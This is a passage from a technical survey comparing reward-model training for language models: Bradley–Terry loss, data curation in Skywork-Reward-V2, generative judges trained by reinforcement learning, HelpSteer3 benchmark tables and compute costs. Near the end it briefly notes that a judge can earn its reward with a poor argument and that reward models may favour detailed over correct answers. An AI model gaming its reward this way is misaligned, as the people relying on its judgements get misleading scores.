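These policy experiments don't isolate the effect of the loss because they also vary the data, the base model or the prompts, and the effects are large. In HelpSteer2-Preference, replacing PPO with REINFORCE changed the Arena Hard score by 26 points with the same reward model. SMORM's policies beat those trained with plain Bradley–Terry, but SMORM also learned from ratings.

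### Better data for the same loss

Bradley–Terry is still the common choice for scalar reward models, which output one score per answer, according to *CAMEL* (2026).

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much reward models could improve without a change to the loss. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines and code execution when needed. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Over eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and collected more like them. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining data without human help.

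The older Skywork reward model and its successor both use Llama 3.1 8B and the Bradley–Terry loss, but the older one averaged 69.1 across seven benchmarks and the new one averaged 85.8. This gain of almost 17 points from data is much larger than the differences of about a point between pairwise losses. On RewardBench alone, the score rose only from 93.1 to 96.4 because there was little room to improve. The new model also beat a 70-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 73.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6.

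### Reward models that write a judgement

Generative reward models do not use the Bradley–Terry loss. A language model reads one or more answers, writes an assessment, and ends with a score or a verdict. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgement matches the known preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) trained a judge of this kind with GRPO on 10,000 examples, and also trained a separate Bradley–Terry model. According to *S2J* (2025), several well-known generative reward models, including RM-R1 and RRM, use the correctness of the judgement as their only training signal.

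This objective is close to the one Sun and colleagues proposed, which is the probability that the model's ordering matches the annotator's. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the judge chooses A with probability q. Its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when it always chooses A. The Bradley–Terry loss is instead minimized at a score gap of 0.41. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore teaches the judge which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is. A judge that only compares pairs also needs an extra step to produce the scores that PPO or GRPO requires.

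*HelpSteer3-Preference* has the most direct comparison, with Bradley–Terry and generative reward models trained on the same preferences. The Bradley–Terry models used the scaled loss, and the generative models wrote a critique before giving a score.

| Training data | RM-Bench, Bradley–Terry | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, Bradley–Terry | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 preferences | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
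| English only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative models did better in seven of the eight comparisons. With all the data, the gain on RM-Bench came entirely from higher accuracy in mathematics (82.7% to 91.4%) and code (66.1% to 75.0%). Chat accuracy hardly changed, and safety accuracy fell slightly. Working through a solution evidently helps a model find errors in it.

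But the Bradley–Terry models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the generative ones on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model already trained to reason before answering. When the developers tried the generative method on Llama 3.3 70B, it didn't work. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the Nemotron model, and a Bradley–Terry model built on it would have shown how much.

Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret. The eight-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while the best generative model in the same table, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9, but the Skywork model had far more curated data. On JudgeBench, the Skywork model scored 80.0, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 86.2 and led in reasoning and coding.

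*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a Bradley–Terry label records which answer won but not why. A model trained on mathematics may then learn to reward detailed solutions instead of correct ones. A generative model trained only on whether its verdict is right gets no more information from each label, so it can still earn the reward with a poor argument. Its advantage is that it can use the language model's existing knowledge to check the answer.

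The main drawback of written judgements is the computation they need. A scalar reward model needs about as much as generating one token, while a written judgement can run to hundreds of tokens. *HelpSteer3-Preference* puts the difference at more than 100 times. Averaging 32 judgements per answer raised the best scores to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench, but multiplied the computation by another 32. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes generative reward models as much less practical for reinforcement learning, which has to score a very large number of answers, and uses scalar reward models to train all its policies. To save computation, *CAMEL* makes written reflection depend on the model's confidence, so that not every pair needs it.

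Scalar and generative reward models can also be used together, although *RightDiff* (2026), a generative method from November, treats them as separate families. *S2J* trains its judge without a Bradley–Terry loss, but it uses the eight-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model, which was trained with that loss, as an auxiliary source of reward.
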